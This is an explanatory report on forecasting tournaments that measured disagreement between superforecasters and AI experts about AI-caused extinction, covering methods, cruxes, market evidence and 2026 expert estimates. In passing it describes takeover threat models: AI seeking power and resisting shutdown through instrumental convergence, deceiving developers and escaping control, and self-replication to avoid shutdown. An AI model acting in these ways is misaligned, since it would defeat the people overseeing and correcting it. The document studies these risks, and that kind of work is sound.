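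FRI had anticipated part of the problem. In a 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues called for training in judging probabilities below 1%, and for answer formats that let people express such judgements reliably. Karger later said that the XPT had "largely papered over" these issues and used the standard approach. The survey is therefore a reason to doubt the exact values of both 0.38% and 3%, but it doesn't favour either group.

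The definition of extinction may matter as well. The tournament set the threshold at 5,000 survivors, so a collapse that left 10,000 people with no prospect of rebuilding would not count as extinction. An AI takeover that was permanent but left nearly everyone alive would count as neither extinction nor a catastrophe. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% therefore excludes some irreversible outcomes that readers may care about.

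However, the strict threshold explains little of the dispute. Dividing each group's estimate for extinction by its estimate for catastrophe gives the chance it saw of an AI catastrophe killing nearly everyone. This was about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts, though the figures are approximate because they are ratios of medians. The groups disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen at all, with the experts' estimate between five and six times the superforecasters'.

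In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that such numbers are a good way to begin a serious conversation. "P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster, and people who quote one often don't say which disaster they mean or by when. Harford notes that Tetlock's solution to vague predictions was to define the event, set a deadline and wait, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everybody's death. He also notes that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation.

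The XPT escapes some of this because it supplied definitions and dates and made people write down their reasons. Another of Harford's examples is harder to answer. Planners at a mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but did not think seriously about whether mainframes or laptops and games consoles would provide it. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless to the company. Similarly, two people who both put extinction at 1% would want different safeguards if one feared engineered pathogens and the other feared a system that resists being shut down.

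Karger's defence of the numbers is more modest than the claim Harford attacks. He told Rodriguez and Harris that policy debates already assume these risks are large enough to matter, but that people rarely state the figure they start from. With published estimates, they can say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and why. That is a good reason to collect the estimates, whether or not they are right.

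### Who took part

About 500 people applied to the tournament. FRI approached researchers in universities, companies and think tanks, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. The recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they qualified. Karger called the result a convenience sample, and said the experts were perhaps younger than people would expect. He contrasted it with surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which start from a defined list of computer science authors.

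In FRI's report on the tournament, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Matthews's 2023 article mistakenly gives 42% as the share of all respondents. Based on the two groups' percentages, the overall share would be about a quarter if everyone had answered the question.

Shared membership of the movement could partly explain why experts on other risks came so close to the AI experts' estimate. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence for that estimate than it appears. But people who already fear extinction have a reason to go to the movement's meetups, so attendance doesn't show whether the fear or the involvement came first. Karger was not very worried about how the experts were selected, because their estimates resembled those in earlier surveys of specialists.

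Three superforecasters told Karger that they did not want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. He suggested that the most worried experts may also have stayed away, preferring to spend the time reducing the danger. If many people in both groups stayed away for these reasons, the tournament understated the disagreement, and a fuller sample would have had a superforecaster median below 0.38% and an expert median above 3%. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out during the tournament. Karger thought this was a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but a smaller one for the final estimates, because those who stayed hardly changed their estimates.

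Participants' accounts raise a more direct doubt about the second premise. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He said many superforecasters suspected the latest advances were just more hype, like earlier waves of excitement about AI that had ended in disappointment, and he couldn't get them to examine the subject carefully enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to Judea Pearl's mathematical work on causation, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. He concluded that most changes of mind in the tournament may have been "the blind leading the blind".

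Another participant broadly agreed with McCluskey's criticism but had seen the fault among the people worried about AI. According to this participant, most of them had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious critiques of their position. The online platform was not designed for discussing particular disagreements in depth.

These are two people's impressions, and the first is hard to reconcile with the tournament's 32 AI experts. But FRI spread its experts across mixed teams, so a participant could easily have met few of them. The two critics disagree about AI but agree that the level of technical knowledge was poor, which makes it harder to attribute their complaints to partisanship.

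Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, gave Rodriguez and Harris a similar account. He said some were excellent, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one type of exchange, an expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion, and neither would make any progress. Karger thought the tournament had asked too many questions, and said he would now give the debates more structure. He also argued that anybody can accuse any study of too little engagement, and that this one got more engagement from its participants than earlier studies had.

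The superforecasters had more opportunity to consider AI risk than respondents to any ordinary survey, but many of them may have spent little time on the technical arguments. If McCluskey is right about how many dismissed recent progress as hype, their 0.38% estimate rested partly on a belief that turned out to be wrong in the following years.

### What investors expected

Financial markets provide a check on the forecasts, using people whom FRI did not choose and who had money at stake. The interest-rate argument that Matthews took from Halperin, Chow and Mazlish applies to disastrous AI as well as beneficial AI, because people who expect to die have as little reason to save as people who expect to be rich. It also avoids the problem with the Brier score, because someone who foresees extinction can benefit from being right by borrowing and spending before it happens.

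Interest rates in mid-2023 did not indicate that investors expected either outcome soon. Matthews replied that markets missed the pandemic, which shows that investors can overlook a catastrophe. But almost nobody outside Wuhan knew about the virus in December 2019, whereas people had argued publicly about AI for years. A better reason for caution about this evidence is that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress after 2022, and investors may have done so too.

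Halperin, Chow and Mazlish have since developed the argument into a research paper. They used data from many countries to show that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. They still regard these rates as a promising way to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

However, interest rates can't settle the dispute between the superforecasters and the experts. A 3% chance of extinction spread evenly from 2022 to 2100 is about 0.04% a year, and a 0.38% chance is about 0.005% a year. In the standard model, an annual risk of death raises the interest rate by roughly the same amount, so the two estimates imply rates that differ by less than 0.04 percentage points, and long-term rates often move more than that in a day.

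## Why debate did not bring the two groups together

The third of XPT participants who were most worried about AI put the risk of extinction at 11%, about a hundred times the 0.115% given by the least worried third. Yet both groups expected much the same over the next ten years. They must therefore disagree about what happens after that, or about what to assume when evidence is scarce. One such assumption, that a low starting estimate is the right default, is the last premise of the argument for trusting the superforecasters.

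### A second debate, with fewer people and more time

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected the debate had been too shallow to change anyone's mind. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

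FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended or approved them.

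Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read essays on the dangers of AI, and most of them joined question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views.

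The two groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI counted either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned participants' median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the most worried sceptic forecast a 2% chance, and the least worried concerned participant forecast 2.4%.

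Little of that small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate to correct a typing error.

Misunderstanding does not explain the result well either. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. This is only moderate evidence, because FRI had picked sceptics who had stayed below 1% through months of argument in the XPT. Participants in such projects also often keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

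### What would change their minds

FRI asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Almost all the questions had to resolve by 2030. Participants and staff suggested about 250, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would consider the risk from AI if it happened. FRI then calculated the risk estimate that a "no" would imply, since the two estimates, weighted by likelihood, must average to the participant's present one.

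FRI used these numbers to calculate how much a person should expect to learn from the answer to each question, and how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they both knew it. The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown on its own.

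The pair in the middle of FRI's ranking for this question were a sceptic, whom FRI called Blake, and a concerned participant, whom it called Yael. Their estimates of existential catastrophe were as follows.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

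Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, and FRI combined these into 22%. FRI weighted the two possible gaps by that probability and reported an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%. The rounded figures in the table give a reduction of about 1 point. FRI measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which probably explains the difference.

A "yes" would widen the disagreement between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move. Their views would come closer only if the evaluators found nothing, which would make Yael a little less worried. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake to a "yes". The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic put the chance of a "yes" at only 1%.

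Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. Sceptics with very low estimates may therefore expect little change because they don't expect to see alarming evidence, even if they would take it seriously.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported in September 2026 that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, AI systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control and would need to get much better at evading oversight and resisting shutdown to do so. The crux's wording may cause trouble before 2030. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "avoiding shutdown" meant keeping spare copies on several commercial cloud services or the far harder task of breaking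 into secure computing centres.

Several popular topics did not matter to the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year to 2030. Mathematics also mattered little. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, compared with the concerned participants' 10%, but AI's success would have left the sceptics' median estimate of extinction risk at 0.12%. By their own account, AI's rapid progress in mathematics since then gives the sceptics little reason to worry more about extinction.

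The conditional forecasts were also unstable. FRI asked twice about a scenario in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe after such events was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question. It was 17% when they spent about an hour, below the 25% they had started with, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

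### When powerful AI arrives

Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains a small part of the dispute. In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when they assumed AGI by 2070, and experts tripled theirs. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six, which closed a little under a fifth of the gap on a logarithmic scale, but the gap in percentage points grew. The assumption didn't remove all disagreement about timing, since one person could still expect AGI in 2035 and another in 2069.

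The two groups in the 2023 study gave similar odds that powerful AI would arrive this century, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The concerned participants' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

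The sceptics gave several reasons for this delay of centuries. They expected that some important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also thought societies might decide not to use what they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 without being widely deployed, while the median in the concerned group was 4%.

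Some sceptics also argued that language models only model language, and that dangerous AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs. This argument looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes great advances within a year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and usefulness for AI research. The expectation that people would adopt AI slowly has held up better, since AI has so far had little effect on employment or economic output.

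Faster economic growth would not settle the disagreement, because participants differed on what it would mean for the risk. The concerned participants' median forecast was a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics' was 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean more danger, eight thought it would mean less because it would suggest that people had kept very capable AI under control, and four thought it would make no difference.

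### How dangerous it would be

Both sides answered a further survey about particular outcomes, and FRI asked separately about AI killing most of humanity. All figures are medians.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |
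| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of several severe outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of those outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The two groups were much closer on the risk of people misusing AI than on the risk of AI causing extinction on its own. So their main disagreement was about what goals a very capable system would have.

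The concerned participants relied on an idea called instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, an AI will probably do better at it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so systems with different goals could all come to seek power. Humans would then be competitors for resources and a possible threat to these systems.

The sceptics answered that this had hardly any empirical support, that deception and violence have serious drawbacks, and that AI trained on human writing would probably pick up human values. They also thought that few of the goals an AI might have would require everyone's death. One asked who would try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. That is a good reply to the fear of deliberate extermination, but a weaker one to the concerned participants' other fear, that an AI might use up what people need to live without caring whether they survived.

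Some of the gap comes from disagreement about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Judging by their answers to the 60% question and their final estimates of existential catastrophe, the sceptics thought about one in eight AI disasters that killed most people would end in extinction or permanent collapse, while the concerned group thought about five in eight would. But the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI would kill most people still differed by a factor of 32.

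### Who bears the burden of proof

Both groups thought extraordinary claims needed extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptical group thought it was the claim that humanity would die out within decades, while the worried group thought it was the claim that humanity would keep living safely alongside something more intelligent than itself.

Besides citing humanity's long survival, the sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly, that theories about complex events usually fail, and that extinction needs a long chain of things to go wrong. If there were five steps, each depending on the one before, the probability of extinction would be about 3% with a 50% chance at each step, and about 0.1% with a 25% chance. Moderate differences at each step could therefore produce a gap as wide as the one between the XPT's AI experts and the sceptics.

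Multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction gives too low an estimate if people judge each step separately. An AI that had already deceived its developers and escaped their control would be more likely than most to succeed at the remaining steps. People can also describe survival as requiring several steps, in which researchers learn to control AI, companies use what they learn, and governments restrain anyone who doesn't. A concerned participant called the first way of reasoning "default-success" and the second "default-failure".

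One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary noticed that the sceptics left out the second chain when they listed the concerned side's best arguments. If the sceptics had missed it, they understood their opponents less well than FRI concluded, and on a very important point. However, FRI quotes only one concerned participant who raised it in that survey.

Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence about the risk from AI than about the risk from asteroids, because people have always faced the threat of asteroids but have never lived alongside AI more capable than themselves.

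The concerned side also has a historical argument. Large mammals died out on most continents as humans spread across the world. Matthews noted in Vox in March 2024 that the Neanderthals disappeared too, and compared advanced AI to the arrival of a superhuman alien species. The best objection is that people build AI, choose what it learns from and can test it before release, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. Many less intelligent species also survive alongside people. The argument relies on a single case of a species becoming so dominant, which is weak evidence for a forecast of 20%.

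Readers of FRI's summary disagreed about whether the concerned participants' reliance on long theoretical arguments should count against them. One suspected special pleading, unless these participants also trusted such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent to cite. The response was that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for relying on them, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a bad sign. The point about failing to persuade has some force, but it assumes that superforecasters are good judges of theoretical arguments about AI, which their poor forecasts of AI progress give some reason to doubt.

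The sceptics' own long-range forecasts make it harder to treat an AI disaster as an extraordinary claim. FRI asked about a set of severe outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of them within 1,000 years, not far below the concerned participants' 40%. The concerned placed nearly all of that risk before 2100. The sceptics gave 7.6% for the period before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the rest of the millennium. (FRI took each median separately, so they do not add up to 30%.)

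80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this finding, but the longer period accounts for only part of the agreement. The concerned participants' final estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Using the wider set of outcomes reduced that ratio to less than five for the same period, and extending the forecast to 1,000 years reduced it to 1.3. The sceptics may be right to start with a low estimate of literal extinction by 2100, but their figure of 7.6% shows that they did not start with a low estimate of serious harm from AI.

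Matthews finished the March 2024 article still unsure which side to believe, but with a better idea of why the question is hard. That is a fair reading of the study, because the two sides disagree more about how to reason without precedents than about the next few years. Neither side starts from neutral assumptions, and events are unlikely to show soon who is right.

### Whether estimates have moved since

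In 2023 Matthews suggested that estimates of a danger tend to fall as people come to understand it. FRI's more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives this some support. For an AI-related catastrophe, its experts gave a 0.3% chance by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. The XPT's AI experts had given 0.35% and 5%, and its superforecasters 0.01% and 0.73%. If the two studies define catastrophe the same way, expert estimates for 2050 have moved towards those of the superforecasters during four years of rapid progress in AI. But the panel surveyed different people from the XPT, whose experts were a convenience sample with strong ties to effective altruism. A differently chosen group might have given lower figures in 2022 as well.

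Well-known researchers publicly gave much higher numbers in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger gave that estimate after a colleague at the AI company resigned with a warning about superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) gives the period as ten years, and adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome".

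These figures do not show that experts in general have become more worried. Journalists sought out people with striking views in the week of a resignation, and the estimates covered different outcomes and deadlines. The most concerned third of XPT participants had already given 11% in 2022, and the concerned participants of 2023 had finished at 20%. Hubinger's estimate is, however, unusually high for a ten-year period, since the expert panel gave only 2% for a catastrophe by 2050. Hinton said that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

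Another warning that week came from Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI safe. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now thinks there is a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous and permanent results. Among FRI's cruxes, the 2030 question that the concerned participants found most informative was whether at least three of five named researchers, including Christiano, would halve their estimates of existential catastrophe. If they did, the concerned participants' median would fall from 25% to 6%.

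Of the nine sceptics who answered that question, seven said the researchers' change of mind would not affect their own estimates. One said these researchers seemed to think so differently that there was little reason to follow them. The sceptics would learn most from a change among superforecasters. They gave a 5% chance that the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030, and said that if this happened, their own estimate of existential catastrophe would rise to 1%.
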